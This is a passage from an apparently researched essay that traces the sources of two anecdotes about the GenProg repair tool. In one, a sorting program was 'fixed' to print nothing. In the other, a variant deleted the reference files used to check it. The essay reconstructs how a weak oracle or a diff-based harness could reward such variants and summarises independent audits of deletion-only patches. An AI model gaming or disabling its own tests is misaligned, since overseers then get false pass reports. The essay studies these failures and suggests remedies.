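Other parts of the paper changed more. For the journal, Lehman and colleagues renamed the group of anecdotes that includes the GenProg passage from "Selection Gone Wild" to "Misspecified Fitness Functions". The original version said that Ofria "won the fight against these clever organisms", and the journal version says that he "found a successful fix". The journal version also omits a joke about why Punch's physicists had left. The GenProg passage kept the phrases "rogue candidate" and "creative mischief".

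Weimer, Forrest and Schulte therefore had about two years to correct the passage, and its facts did not change. This is slight evidence that the passage is accurate, since a co-author who clearly remembered the incident differently would probably have asked for a change, though one with only a vague memory would have had no reason to. Weimer did not adopt the longer version in his own teaching, and in 2021 he was still using the wording of his 2013 slides.

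## What the papers cited for the stories contain

In their survey, Lehman and colleagues cite the printed abstract of Weimer's keynote for the sorting story and a 2010 paper by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer for the deleted-file story. Neither text contains the story it is cited for. The 2010 paper is still useful because it describes how evolved assembly programs behaved in the group's own test set-up.

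### The printed abstract

The three-page entry in the conference proceedings consists of a one-page abstract and a list of 24 references. In the abstract, Weimer says he will give an overview of program repair, centred on GenProg, and then pose three challenges to his audience. He does not mention a sorting program, a deleted file or Lincoln Labs. The closest he comes is promising, "time permitting", "a frank discussion of mistakes made and lessons learned with GenProg".

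That sentence cites the group's 2012 study of 105 bugs. *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013) lists the eight large open-source programs used in the study, with their sizes and tests. They include a compiler for Basic, a web server and the interpreters for PHP and Python, but no sorting program. Weimer probably cited the study to identify GenProg, not to support the account of the mistakes.

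Lehman and colleagues understandably cited the abstract in the proceedings. It is the formal record of Weimer's talk, and a talk leaves little else to cite in an academic paper. But the abstract is evidence only that Weimer planned to talk about mistakes, so anyone citing the sorting story itself has to cite the slides.

The abstract does contain the general argument that the sorting story illustrates. Weimer urges his colleagues to work on generating test oracles, "not just test data generation". Many tools could already generate inputs for a program, but it was still hard to decide whether the output was right, and a test that checks only whether a list is in order fails to do this. We can't tell from the abstract whether Weimer already had the sorting example when he wrote it.

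### Evolving assembly code

The paper cited for the deleted-file story is a four-page one that Schulte and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in Antwerp in September 2010. They wanted GenProg to work on programs written in languages other than C. Any compiled program can be turned into assembly code, and edits to assembly are also finer. The C version of GenProg moves whole statements, so it cannot directly fix a call that passes two arguments in the wrong order.

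They represent a program as a list of instructions, one for each line of the assembly file that the compiler produces. For Java, they use bytecode, the compiled form of the program. The search can copy, delete or swap instructions, but it never changes the contents of an instruction. Crossover combines two variants instead of a variant and the original program. As in the C version, fault localisation guides the edits. Deletions and swaps favour instructions that the failing test executes, while copied instructions tend to come from code that the passing tests execute.

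The populations of 40, the limit of ten generations and the weighted count of tests passed all came from the C version. Mutation produced 90% of the new variants and crossover the other 10%. A typical program came with five tests that it passed and one that it failed. Schulte and colleagues ran the search 100 times on each program, and compared the results with those of the C version:

| Program | Task | Lines of assembly code | Successful runs out of 100, C | Successful runs out of 100, assembly |
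| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| uniq (Ultrix version) | Handling duplicate text | 486 | 100 | 75 |
| look (Ultrix version) | Dictionary lookup | 541 | 99 | 60 |
| look (another version) | Dictionary lookup | 565 | 100 | 98 |
| units | Unit conversion | 1,494 | 7 | 2 |
| deroff | Document processing | 7,041 | 97 | 1 |
| nullhttpd | Web server | 6,933 | 36 | 1 |
| indent | Code formatting | 15,428 | 7 | 1 |

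The assembly search did well on the three smallest programs and almost never succeeded on the other four. Schulte and colleagues report that a repair in assembly takes only 17% more work on average than one in C. They get this figure by dividing the average number of test-suite evaluations in a successful run by the average success rate, which hides the weak results. For nullhttpd alone, the same calculation gives about 2,700 evaluations per repair in assembly and 220 in C. Calculating the evaluations per repair for each program and then averaging them gives a figure about three times as high for assembly as for C. Settings better suited to assembly code raised the success rate for deroff from 1% to 21%.

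Most of the repairs needed very few edits, which surprised the researchers. Some needed only a single swap of two instructions. The researchers also wrote the faulty greatest-common-divisor program in C, Haskell and Java, and the same set-up repaired all three. In 500 runs for each language, it found two different solutions in C, ten in Haskell and one in Java.

None of these programs sorts anything. Schulte and colleagues do not mention a variant that deleted a file, or a run like the one Lehman and colleagues describe, in which many variants suddenly got perfect scores.

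### Variants that misbehaved

The paper does support the story's background. The edits are made without checking whether the result is safe, so a variant could in principle run arbitrary code on the machine that tested it. Schulte and colleagues therefore ran the variants in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Many variants corrupted their own memory, and Linux's built-in security measures routinely shut them down. Some ignored the usual signals to stop. The standard tools for turning assembly code into a working program also often hung on mutated files, so the researchers set a time limit of eight seconds.

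They left out atris, a Tetris game, and flex, which generates programs that scan text, because the test set-up did not sufficiently isolate "runaway and ill-behaved variants". So by 2010, three people who later co-authored the survey were running assembly variants that disturbed the tests badly enough to rule out two of their nine programs, and a variant that deleted a file would have been consistent with that behavior.

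The paper offers no basis for identifying the deleted-file incident with the trouble over atris or flex. "Runaway" suggests programs that would not stop, and Schulte and colleagues do not say what the "ill-behaved" ones did. The problems they do describe are crashes and hangs, which normally make a variant fail its tests, whereas the damage in the deleted-file story makes a variant pass. A virtual machine would not have prevented that damage, because it protects the computer outside it, and the variant and the test files can both be inside.

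The paper may omit the story because four pages leave little room for anecdotes and a mistake in a test script is not a research result. But it has a subsection on evaluation and safety, where a variant that destroyed the means of judging it would have been a memorable example. This makes the omission harder to explain if the incident had already happened. It may have happened later, since the group kept working with assembly code until well after 2010 and the keynote was not until August 2013. In that case, Lehman and colleagues would have cited the paper as a description of the method.

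Schulte and colleagues warn that a repair may damage behaviour that no passing test protects, but add that this "has not been a problem in practice". The remark seems at first to contradict both stories. It makes sense only if it refers to the new assembly experiments, because Forrest and Weimer had published examples of such damage in C programs only a year earlier, including the patch to indent that removed the handling of comments.

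Even there, the remark has little evidence behind it. Of the 238 successful runs in assembly, 233 were on the three small programs, and the researchers leave a careful evaluation of repair quality to future work. The remark is also about real fixes that lose an untested feature, so it doesn't apply to the deleted-file story, in which the program was still broken and the test wrongly passed it.

### The nearest matches in the group's other papers

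If the cited papers lack the stories, the group might have told them elsewhere. The closest match to the sorting story is in the article by Le Goues and colleagues that appeared online in June 2013, about two months before the keynote. They consider a patch to the web server nullhttpd that replaces the whole body of the request-handling function with `return null`. The patched server survives the attack in the failing test because it no longer processes any requests. To exclude such patches, they suggest a test that fetches the front page and compares it with the expected output.

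This passage contains the main elements of the two stories, a program that passes a weak test by doing nothing and a test that compares output with a known answer. But the authors use the patch to illustrate why GenProg needs passing tests as well as a failing one, and don't present it as something that happened. They come closer to reporting experience later, when they "anecdotally observe" that GenProg, given inadequate tests, is more likely to remove functionality than to create a new security hole, but they don't describe a specific case. Neither story appears in the article, nor does an evaluation by Lincoln Labs.

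Le Goues and colleagues confirm in the article that GenProg's fitness function registers only whether a variant passes each test. This differs from the survey's version of the deleted-file story, where programs earned a better score for output closer to the target. The researchers call pass-or-fail scoring a "crude and possibly misleading" way to measure correctness. They wanted a score that shows how close a variant is to passing, and had tried one in 2010. It used learned invariants, which are conditions that normally hold while a program runs, such as one variable always being larger than another. The new score was more accurate than tests alone in one case study, but they could not make it work for other bugs. So the group had experimented with partial credit before the keynote, but that experiment judged a program by its internal behaviour, not by the difference between two output files.

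The most promising place to look for the deleted-file story is the sequel to the 2010 paper, *Automated Repair of Binary and Assembly Programs for Cooperating Embedded Devices* (2013). In it, Schulte, DiLorenzo and colleagues extended the method to executables and ran it on Nokia smartphones. They isolated the variants in a light sandbox made from standard Linux tools, including chroot, which confines a program to part of the file system, and ulimit, which caps the resources it can use. Their comparison includes atris and flex, the two programs missing from the 2010 comparison. The search repaired atris in 5 of 100 runs on the executable, and flex in 1 of 100 on the assembly code.

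The paper also uses the merge sort from the group's Air Force report and adds a second version written in C++. The search repaired the C++ version in all 100 runs on assembly code and in 79 on the executable. Neither story appears in the paper's description of the method or in its results for repairing assembly code and executables, and the paper does not credit any of this work to Lincoln Labs. Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, picked out two remarks from a later page, "Sandboxing is crucial" and "no evidence of introduced bugs". The first fits what the group had learned about ill-behaved variants, and the second repeats the optimism of 2010.

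Neither story appears in the final report to the Air Force Research Laboratory, although a military sponsor might have been interested in a test at a defence laboratory. The report's main evaluation is the study of 105 bugs, which the group ran itself on computers rented from Amazon. GenProg repaired 55 of the bugs.

### Two dissertations and a retrospective

Doctoral dissertations have more room for failed experiments than conference papers, and two members of the group wrote theirs at about the right time. Le Goues (2013) finished *Automatic Program Repair Using Genetic Programming* in May, three months before the keynote. Weimer was her adviser, and Forrest sat on the examining committee. The table of contents lists a section called "What constitutes a valid repair?" and a longer one on repair quality, with separate descriptions of patches for nullhttpd, openldap, lighttpd, PHP and the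 file server wu-ftpd. No heading mentions a sorting program, a deleted file or Lincoln Labs. This is weak evidence that the dissertation omits the stories, because a two-sentence anecdote would not need a heading.

Schulte's dissertation, *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, is about how many random edits a program can absorb without any visible change in its behaviour. Its history of GenProg covers the method, the study of 105 bugs and the prizes, but neither story. Schulte does acknowledge the general problem that a variant which passes every test often computes a slightly different function from the original, and that the tests cannot detect the difference. The deleted-file story would most naturally belong in his fifth chapter, which covers repairing assembly code and executables and draws on the 2013 smartphone paper. That chapter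 is the best place to continue the search.

By 2025 the stories were well known, but Le Goues and colleagues tell neither in their retrospective. They do discuss partial tests and repairs that delete functionality, and they recall that using tests instead of a formal specification was controversial at the time. They also defend some deletions, arguing that many security holes are in code that users seldom reach, so removing that code may do more good than harm, especially if the danger is severe and no human operator is available.

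Le Goues and colleagues left the stories out because they were looking back on a particular article from 2012 and took their examples from its experiments. They could cite a test on 12,000 recorded requests for the PHP patch, but they had no such figures for an empty list, and an absurd repair would not have helped their case that deletions are sometimes acceptable. The omission is not a retraction, but Weimer and Forrest, who co-wrote both the retrospective and the 2018 survey, added nothing in the later work to the survey's account.

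### The Lincoln Labs evaluation

The sorting story depends on a test that Weimer attributes to Lincoln Labs, so a report from there would be the best evidence for it. No such report has been found, and no title on the GenProg team's own list of publications refers to work at Lincoln Labs. The list includes Weimer's keynote under "Broad overviews and high-level arguments".

The list would probably omit such a report even if one existed, because it concentrates on work based on GenProg's code by researchers connected with the core team, and outsiders did this evaluation. A general web search also found no report by the laboratory, but that is weak evidence that none exists, since the report may be more than a decade old. Lincoln Labs does defence work, so its staff may have written up the evaluation for internal use only. The evaluation could also have been a brief trial that someone described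 to Weimer in an email.

The laboratory's own publication lists and archives are the next place to look. A report there could provide details missing from the slides, especially which sorting program it was and whether the tests really checked only the order of the output.

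## Whether the stories are technically possible

The patches and test scripts from the two incidents are not public, so any account of how they worked is a reconstruction. GenProg's published design and the documented behaviour of ordinary Unix tools still show much of what each incident would have required. The sorting incident could have happened with nothing more unusual than a weak test, while the deleted-file incident would have required a particular kind of mistake in the test harness.

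### What an order-only test accepts

Write the program's output as a list y of n numbers. An order-only test accepts the list if

for every i from 1 to n − 1, y[i] ≤ y[i+1]

A list fails a check for sorted order only if it contains a neighbouring pair with the larger number first. An empty list or a list with one number has no pairs, so it passes. Logicians call the statement that such a list is sorted vacuously true.

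For the input [3, 1, 2], the order-only test and two stricter oracles give these verdicts:

| Output | Order only | Order and length | Order and same elements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [] | pass | fail | fail |
| [1] | pass | fail | fail |
| [1, 1, 1] | pass | pass | fail |
| [1, 2, 3] | pass | pass | pass |

Checking the length catches the empty list, but a program that prints the smallest input number three times still passes. Only the last oracle defines sorting, and it has to count repeats, or [1, 2] would pass as the sorted form of [2, 1, 2].

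The oracles differ widely in what they accept, even for tiny lists. Of the 40 possible lists of up to three numbers drawn from 1, 2 and 3, the order-only test accepts 20, the check on order and length accepts 10, and the strict oracle accepts one. The strict oracle also works from the input alone, so it needs no stored answer that a program could delete.

A typical checker goes through the list, compares each number with the next and reports a failure if the next is smaller. On an empty list the loop never starts, and the checker reports success. This matches the survey's remark that the empty list "was scored as not being out of order". A checker in C could accidentally behave differently if it stores the length as an unsigned number. Subtracting 1 from a length of 0 then gives an enormous value, and the checker reads past the end of the list and probably crashes.

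### Why an empty output is easy to reach

Here is an invented program with a realistic bug. It counts positions from 0, and its loop stops one step early, which leaves the last two numbers unsorted:

```
1  read all the input into a, and set n to its length
2  i = 0
3  while i < n - 2:            (should be n - 1)
4      swap the smallest number from position i onwards into position i
5      i = i + 1
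6  print the first n numbers of a
7  exit(0)
```

Given [3, 1, 2], the program prints [1, 3, 2] and fails the order-only test, but it prints the right answer for [2, 1, 3]. The example assumes that each line is one statement in GenProg's sense, that line 3 includes the whole loop, and that n and i start at zero.

Leaving swaps aside, GenProg can make 56 single edits to this program: seven deletions and 49 insertions, since it can copy any of the seven statements to a place after any of them. Eight of these edits empty the output whatever the input:

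- deleting line 6, so that nothing prints, or line 1, so that n stays at zero
- inserting a copy of `exit(0)` after line 1, after line 2 or after the loop
- inserting a second copy of line 1 in any of those three places, where it finds no input left and sets n back to zero

Only one edit repairs the program for lists of every length. It inserts a copy of line 4 after the loop, where i has reached the position the loop missed.

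GenProg deletes as often as it inserts, but an insertion also has to pick the right statement to copy, so any particular deletion is seven times as likely as any particular insertion. A random edit to this program is therefore 20 times as likely to empty the output as to repair it. Swaps add more ways to fail, such as exchanging the last two lines. The 20-to-1 ratio illustrates Lehman and colleagues' point that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" for evolution than achieving the real goal.

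The ratio depends on the bug. If line 4 had picked out the largest number instead of the smallest, GenProg might have been unable to make a real repair, because it cannot change the inside of a statement. By contrast, replacing one `if` statement with its `else` branch repaired the merge sort in the group's Air Force report. If the test had checked only that the output was in order, several single edits would probably have let that program pass, but only some of them would have been real repairs.

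The search also needs no intermediate stages to reach a program that outputs nothing. An empty output passes every test that checks only whether the output is in order, so the first variant to produce it gets the maximum score and ends the search.

### The effect of fault localisation

The one real obstacle is that GenProg concentrates its edits on statements that only the failing test reaches, but in a short sorting program every test tends to run every line. Weimer and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, because the statement weights don't help guide the search if the passing and failing tests follow the same path.

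GenProg's 2009 settings allow a rough estimate. Each time GenProg mutates a variant, the probability that it edits a statement that both kinds of test reach is 0.01 × 0.06, or 0.0006. Over ten generations of 40 variants, again ignoring swaps, the invented program would have about a one-in-five chance of producing an empty output and about a one-in-ninety chance of a real repair. In the other 2009 setting, where statements that both kinds of test reach have a weight of 0 instead of 0.01, GenProg would not edit the program at all.

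If the program failed every test, however, each statement that a failing test reaches would have a weight of 1, and the chance of an empty output within the first 40 variants would be about nine in ten. Nobody has reported which version of GenProg Lincoln Labs used or with what settings, so these figures show only that GenProg could easily have produced the result.

Fault localisation also bears on Weimer's claim that the output was "always" empty. If the bug was in a branch that only the failing test reached, the easiest cheat would be to insert an `exit(0)` there. The program would then print nothing for inputs that triggered the bug and sort everything else as before. This would also pass an order-only test, but the output would not always be empty. If "always" is accurate, the edit was in code that every input runs, such as the printing at the end. That would be more likely in a small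 program than in a large one with many branches.

### When the reference file is missing

The deleted-file story depends on what the harness does when the file of correct answers is missing. Suppose it uses diff to compare the program's output with that file and checks the exit code. According to GNU's *Invoking diff*, diff returns 0 if it finds no differences, 1 if it finds some, and 2 for "trouble". A missing file counts as trouble, so diff would return 2.

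Script writers can easily forget the third value. In *info diff*, a message to a GNU mailing list, Boltz (2003) complained that the manual did not explain what "trouble" meant, and joked that it meant trouble for programmers who use diff in their scripts.

Once the reference file has gone, four plausible harnesses treat a broken program very differently:

| Rule in the harness | Program prints nothing | Program prints wrong output | Version it fits best |
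| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass only if diff returns 0 | fail | fail | neither |
| Fail only if diff returns 1 | pass | pass | survey |
| Count the lines of difference; fewer is better | perfect score | perfect score | survey |
| Read a missing file as empty text | pass | fail | slides |

A test script in Go (2009), the source code of the programming language, follows the first rule, which is the safe one. The script collects the output of three small programs in one file and compares that file with `golden.out`. The script is set to stop at the first command that reports an error, so deleting `golden.out` would make the test fail.

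Under the second rule, a program counts as correct unless something proves otherwise. Some real tests work this way. Debian's *good_test*, a nine-line script for a software library, runs a program on three data files, saves the output and fails only if it contains "Differences exist". A program that crashes immediately passes because it never prints that text.

The third rule goes wrong because of where diff writes its messages. The *diff(1p)* page of the POSIX Programmer's Manual, which sets out how diff should behave across Unix systems, requires diff to write differences to standard output and error messages to a separate channel, standard error. It also requires diff to print nothing when the files are identical. A harness that counts lines on standard output therefore counts zero both when the files are identical and when diff only reports an error. If the harness merges the two channels,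 it counts the error message as a line of difference, which gives a good score but not a perfect one.

This rule would also explain why Lehman and colleagues describe a score that rewarded smaller differences from the target output, since counting differing lines has that effect.

The fourth rule can come from diff's `-N` option, which, according to GNU's documentation, treats a missing file as empty if the other file exists. The result can depend on the version of diff, since FreeBSD restored this behaviour only in June 2020, after Neuhauser's report in *Bug 233402*. A harness can also produce the same rule without `-N`. If a shell script reads both files into text variables and compares the variables, a missing file leaves its variable empty.

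### A possible discrepancy between the two versions

Taken literally, the slide and the survey describe different harnesses. A program needs to "output nothing", as in the slide, only under the fourth rule. For all its peers to get perfect scores whatever they printed, as in the survey, the harness must follow the second or third rule.

The discrepancy may be smaller than it looks. Many of the assembly variants that Schulte and colleagues tested crashed, and a program that crashes early usually prints nothing. Under the fourth rule, every such variant would match the missing file as long as the harness ignored the crash. Many programs would suddenly have perfect scores, and anyone who inspected them would find them broken, as the survey describes. Only the claim that all the peers benefited would be an exaggeration. Alternatively, the harness followed the second or third rule, and the empty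 output was an incidental detail that Weimer may have included because it made the patch sound more absurd.

A third explanation is that the program emptied the reference file instead of removing it. Opening an existing file for writing normally erases its contents, even if the program writes nothing. An empty output would then match the empty reference file under all four rules, including the safe one, while any other output would fail. This would fit the slide and require no mistake in the comparison. But Weimer wrote "delete" and the survey describes the files as missing, which both suggest removal.

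GenProg's trimming step raises a further difficulty because it relies on the same tests. If the reference file had been permanently deleted and every program passed, almost any shortened patch would pass too, including one without the deletion. The patch on Weimer's slide therefore makes most sense if GenProg had not trimmed it, or if something restored the file between tests.

### How rearranged instructions could delete a file

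GenProg's assembly edits never change an instruction, so they cannot create a new command to delete a particular file, but they can redirect a command the program already has. Many ordinary programs delete files. OpenBSD's diff, for instance, sometimes creates a temporary file and deletes it straight away.

In assembly code, a program typically calls a function in two steps. It first puts the argument in an agreed place, and then it makes the call. A simplified example looks like this:

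```
put the name of the temporary file in the argument slot
call delete_file
...
put the name of another file in the argument slot
call open_file
```

Swapping the two `call` lines makes the program open the temporary file and delete the other one. The swap leaves both instructions unchanged, and the search can easily make it, since some of the successful repairs by Schulte and colleagues needed only one swap. In C, the file's name and the call to delete it are often in a single statement, which GenProg can only move or copy as a whole. The story is therefore more plausible in assembly, the setting on Weimer's slide.

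It is harder to explain how the program got the right file name. A harness normally compares the output with the reference file after the program has finished, so the program doesn't need to know that file's name. The test might have passed the program the name as an argument, or a common prefix from which the program built the names of several files. The program might also have had a clean-up routine that deleted everything in its working directory, which would explain why the survey describes one program deleting all the target files.

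A variant that jumped to a random place in memory could in theory delete files too, but it would be very unlikely to delete exactly the right ones, so a redirected clean-up routine is a much better guess.

### Why the deletion would outlast one variant

The deletion could help other programs only if they used the same copy of the reference file. GenProg's users have often set it up that way. In UMass' *Automated Bug Repair* (2018), a homework assignment that Le Goues helped to design, students run GenProg on a simplified version of the bug that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on the last day of 2008. Students start GenProg from a directory that contains the faulty program, the script with its 24 tests and the files of expected output. The exercise uses a virtual machine, but the expected outputs are inside it too.

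The larger ManyBugs benchmark, a set of 185 bugs in open-source C programs, also shares files between variants. Le Goues (2014), in *ManyBugs/README*, explains that GenProg gives each variant its own folder for source code, but the compile script copies that code into a shared source tree and builds it there "to save time and configuration energy". The test script mostly ignores the variant's name and tests whatever is in the tree. If one variant damaged a file there, the file would still be damaged for the next. Both set-ups came after the keynote, so they show only that sharing a directory was normal practice among people who knew GenProg well.

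Undated notes from the University of New Mexico describe rerunning Schulte's assembly version of GenProg on bugs from ManyBugs, with a separate copy of the virtual machine for each parallel thread of the search. After each test run, a script removed the variant's assembly file but restored nothing. Deleting the expected-output file would therefore have affected later variants on the same thread but not those on other threads, giving false perfect scores to many variants but not the whole population. The notes' sample script also discards all messages from the tests, so nobody would have seen an error from diff about a missing file.

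The same notes describe a problem that looks a little like the survey's story. On some bugs, including one in the compression program gzip, variants reached the maximum score but failed when the researcher checked them by hand. The researcher responded by requiring a variant to pass every test twice in a row. That helps if a program passes by luck, but it would not help with a deleted reference file, which would still be missing the second time. The notes do not mention any deleted files, so this is probably a different problem.

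To save time, the 2009 version of GenProg stored each variant's score and did not retest identical source code. If the assembly version did the same, variants that had failed before the deletion would have kept their low scores as long as they stayed unchanged. This is another reason to prefer the survey's "many" to its "all".

### Ordinary remedies

A harness can guard against deletion by restoring the reference files from a safe copy before each test. One GNU test script creates a new directory for every run and deletes it afterwards. This protects later runs from leftover files, though a program can still reach files outside the directory. Containers, which package a program with its own file system, can do the same for a whole source tree. UMass' *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* page now points users to a way to run the ManyBugs programs in containers.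 Starting a new container for each variant would undo any deletion, but it would take extra time.

A test harness that restores files without preserving their modification times can make a correct program fail. One of the poor tests that Weimer had found in large open-source programs compared those times with fixed values.

Making the reference files read-only stops a program from overwriting them but not from deleting them. On Unix, permission to delete a file depends on the directory that contains it, so the directory has to be read-only too. Even that does not stop a program that runs as root, the administrator account, which ignores these permissions. The script in the New Mexico notes logs in to its virtual machines as root. It is safer to keep the reference files where the program cannot reach them, for example by copying its output to another machine and comparing it there.

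The virtual machine or chroot jail that Weimer and colleagues recommended in 2009 is a similar barrier, but only if the reference files are outside it.

The harness also needs testing. Before the search begins, GenProg runs what Weimer calls a "sanity check" to confirm that the original program compiles, passes the tests it should pass and fails the ones that show the bug. This catches many set-up errors, but it would have missed both faults in the stories, because the original sorting program would have printed a list out of order and failed as expected, and the reference file would still have been in place.

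Two more trials would cover both. The first is Weimer's check that an empty program fails. The second is to remove the reference file by hand and confirm that the harness rejects both a program that prints nothing and one that prints nonsense. Anyone who discovers the fault after a search has started also has to delete GenProg's stored test results, because the false perfect scores will otherwise remain after the harness is fixed.

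## What independent audits show about GenProg's patches

The patches from GenProg's largest early experiment are public, unlike those in the two stories. In 2015, researchers from outside the GenProg group examined all of them. They found patched programs that passed their tests by doing less than before, and test scripts that passed programs with the wrong output.

### The 55 repairs

GenProg's best-known result comes from *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012). Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues ran the tool on 105 defects in eight open-source C programs and reported that it repaired 55, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computer time. They found the defects by searching each program's history for changes that had made a failing test pass. For each defect, they ran ten GenProg searches in parallel and counted a patch as a repair if the patched program passed its whole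 test suite.

Of the 55 repairs, 28 were for the PHP interpreter, 17 were for libtiff (a library for image files), and the remaining ten were for the other six programs.

When the researchers let all ten searches run to the end, they collected 318 different patches. They wrote that they had not inspected all of these by hand. They compared only two with the developers' fixes and judged both to be functionally as good. Qi and colleagues later pointed out that GenProg had produced one of the two with human hints about where to look.

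### Wrong output, passing score

Qi and colleagues, all at MIT, downloaded the 414 patches in the published results (a figure that presumably includes duplicates). They applied each one, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs in its test suite and compared the output with the correct output. They found that 304 patches gave a wrong result on at least one input, even though GenProg returns a patch only after the program has passed all its tests. The remaining 110 were plausible patches, and they covered 18 defects. GenProg had no plausible patch for the other 37 defects it had reportedly repaired.

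All 304 failures came from PHP and libtiff. In libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited with code 0, not whether its output was correct. These scripts let through 137 bad patches out of 155. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's developers had written the scripts.

In PHP, 167 of 196 patches were bad. (The audit also gives the figure as 138, but only 167 agrees with its total.) The cause was the test harness, which ran PHP's test script on the patched interpreter and counted some crashes as passes. A patch could also pass without a crash if it made the script exit normally after a test had failed.

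On the slides for their conference talk, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) showed a PHP patch that GenProg's harness had accepted. They wrote it as `main(){ exit(0); }`, a program that exits as soon as it starts. They may have simplified the code to fit a slide, as Weimer did. But a PHP interpreter patched this way could not have run the test script either, so the script would have reported no failures and the harness would have recorded a pass.

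That patch is the closest documented parallel to both stories. The program does nothing and passes, as in the sorting story, and it also disables the script that tests it, the essential event in the deleted-file story. The main difference from the deleted-file story is that the damage lasts only while the patched interpreter is in use, so it would not give other variants perfect scores.

The audit also makes the deleted-file story more believable, because it shows that competent researchers can build a harness that rewards a broken program. The GenProg researchers did so in their most prominent study, and the false passes were published. Weimer had described the PHP fault on his 2013 slides, so he knew about at least part of the problem two years before the audit appeared.

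### Repair by deletion

The 110 plausible patches matter more for the sorting story, because the patched programs did produce the right output on every test. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of these patches, however complicated their text looked, had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or inserting one `return` or `exit`.

Only five of the 414 patches were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 defects. To show that the other plausible patches were wrong, the auditors wrote new tests that the patched programs failed. They also compared the patches with the developers' fixes, and the comparison supported their verdicts.

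Usually, the failing test was the only one that used a particular feature, so removing the feature stopped the failure without causing any other test to fail. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress normal files. Another removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which brought back an old security hole that an attacker could use to run code on the victim's machine.

Deleting code can also be the right repair. Python's developers fixed a bug in the handling of two-digit years by removing 17 lines of special-case code, and GenProg removed the same lines. According to the auditors' slides, all of GenProg's correct patches only delete code. The tests could not distinguish these patches from the harmful deletions, because the difference depends on whether the developers still wanted the code.

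Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in GenProg's first papers, which came before the 2012 study. Of the 11 defects they examined from those papers, nine had patches that simply deleted functionality. The only two with correct patches were in example programs of fewer than 30 lines.

A repair that makes a sorting program output nothing is therefore an extreme case of what GenProg usually did. Most of the audited deletions removed one poorly tested feature and left the rest of the program working, because other tests compared its output with known answers. A program can lose all its output and still pass only if its tests are as weak as the libtiff scripts or the test on Weimer's slide, which checked only the order of the output.

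### Kali, a tool that can only delete

If most plausible patches just removed functionality, a program that only removed functionality should find about as many. Qi and colleagues built such a program, Kali. It ranks statements by how likely they are to be connected with the bug and takes the top 500. It then tries three kinds of change in a fixed order: forcing an `if` to always go one way, inserting a `return`, and removing a statement. This gives fewer than 1,700 candidates for each defect listed in the results, and Kali usually found its patches within tens of minutes.

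The auditors ran Kali with corrected test scripts and compared it with GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair replaces GenProg's evolutionary search with random search. AE, a later tool from Weimer's group, searches in a fixed order.

| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
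| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | not applicable | 27 | 3 |

On these defects, GenProg's evolutionary search did no better than Kali's systematic deletion. Removing code was enough to pass the test suites for about a quarter of the defects, even though the suites belonged to established software and contained about 10,000 tests in all. So the sorting story could be true even if testing at Lincoln Labs was not unusually careless.

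The auditors then tried adding more tests, the remedy Weimer recommends on his sorting slide. They corrected the scripts, added the tests that had exposed the bad patches, and repeated every GenProg run that had ended in an incorrect patch. These runs produced 13 new patches, all incorrect, for two defects. After the auditors added two more tests to rule those out, GenProg produced no patches.

Better tests removed the false repairs but didn't lead to real ones. Each repeated run used its original random seed, so more runs with new seeds might have found a correct patch. But the auditors suspected that GenProg could not produce most of the correct patches, since it can only rearrange statements that the program already contains. Long and Rinard, two of the auditors, had built a tool called SPR that could make a wider range of edits. Those edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects,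 and GenProg could have made only three of those patches.

This result casts doubt on the 2018 survey's claim that the sorting program was eventually repaired properly. More tests did help with nullhttpd, so a proper repair is possible, but we can't assume there was one without knowing what the bug was.

### How GenProg's authors responded

Qi and colleagues were independent of the GenProg group but had an interest in the outcome, because their paper recommends SPR and its successor Prophet, which competed with GenProg. Bias is a small worry here because they published the new tests and their analysis of each patch, they thanked Weimer for "very useful and enlightening feedback" on parts of a draft, and the GenProg group accepted much of the criticism.

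The UMass page for ManyBugs, the larger collection of defects that grew out of the 105, has the fullest acknowledgement. It explains that the tests came from each program's developers, concedes that some of these suites are inadequate for strong claims about correctness, and calls libtiff's "particularly weak". It also thanks Qi and colleagues for studying the problem and directs readers to the auditors' stricter scripts. In 2017, four ManyBugs authors, including Weimer and Forrest, published a two-page note that answers some of the criticisms and gives results with other harnesses.

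The corrections came in stages. Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues report in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (2015) that they modified all the defect set-ups and validated them more rigorously. By the time Qi and colleagues submitted their audit, the group had fixed the misread crashes, but the harness still ran PHP's tests on the patched interpreter and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code. On its *Experiments* page, squaresLab now calls the 2012 set deprecated, discourages its use and mentions "important corrections" in the later release.

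The project's home page, also from squaresLab, nevertheless repeats the claim that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs. How misleading this is depends partly on what "repair" means. The group defines a repair as a change that makes a program pass its tests. The libtiff patches meet that definition because they passed the test scripts as written. The PHP patches that crashed the test script do not meet any sensible definition, because the tests never finished.

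### A second set of tests

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured patch quality with tests withheld from GenProg. Le Goues is one of the paper's four authors, so this was not an independent audit, but GenProg's search could not tailor patches to the withheld tests.

The researchers collected 998 buggy student versions of six small programs from an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. The tasks included finding the median of three numbers and the smallest of four, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each task had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and the researchers built the other mostly with KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a program.

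The main experiment used the 778 versions that passed at least one of the instructor's tests and failed at least one. GenProg tried 80 times to repair each version, using all or some of those tests, and found a patch for about 60% of the versions. The researchers ran the patched programs on the tests that GenProg had not used. The median patch failed 25% of these tests, and the average patch failed 31%. Trimming a patch to its necessary edits, which GenProg's creators had hoped would help, made no difference.

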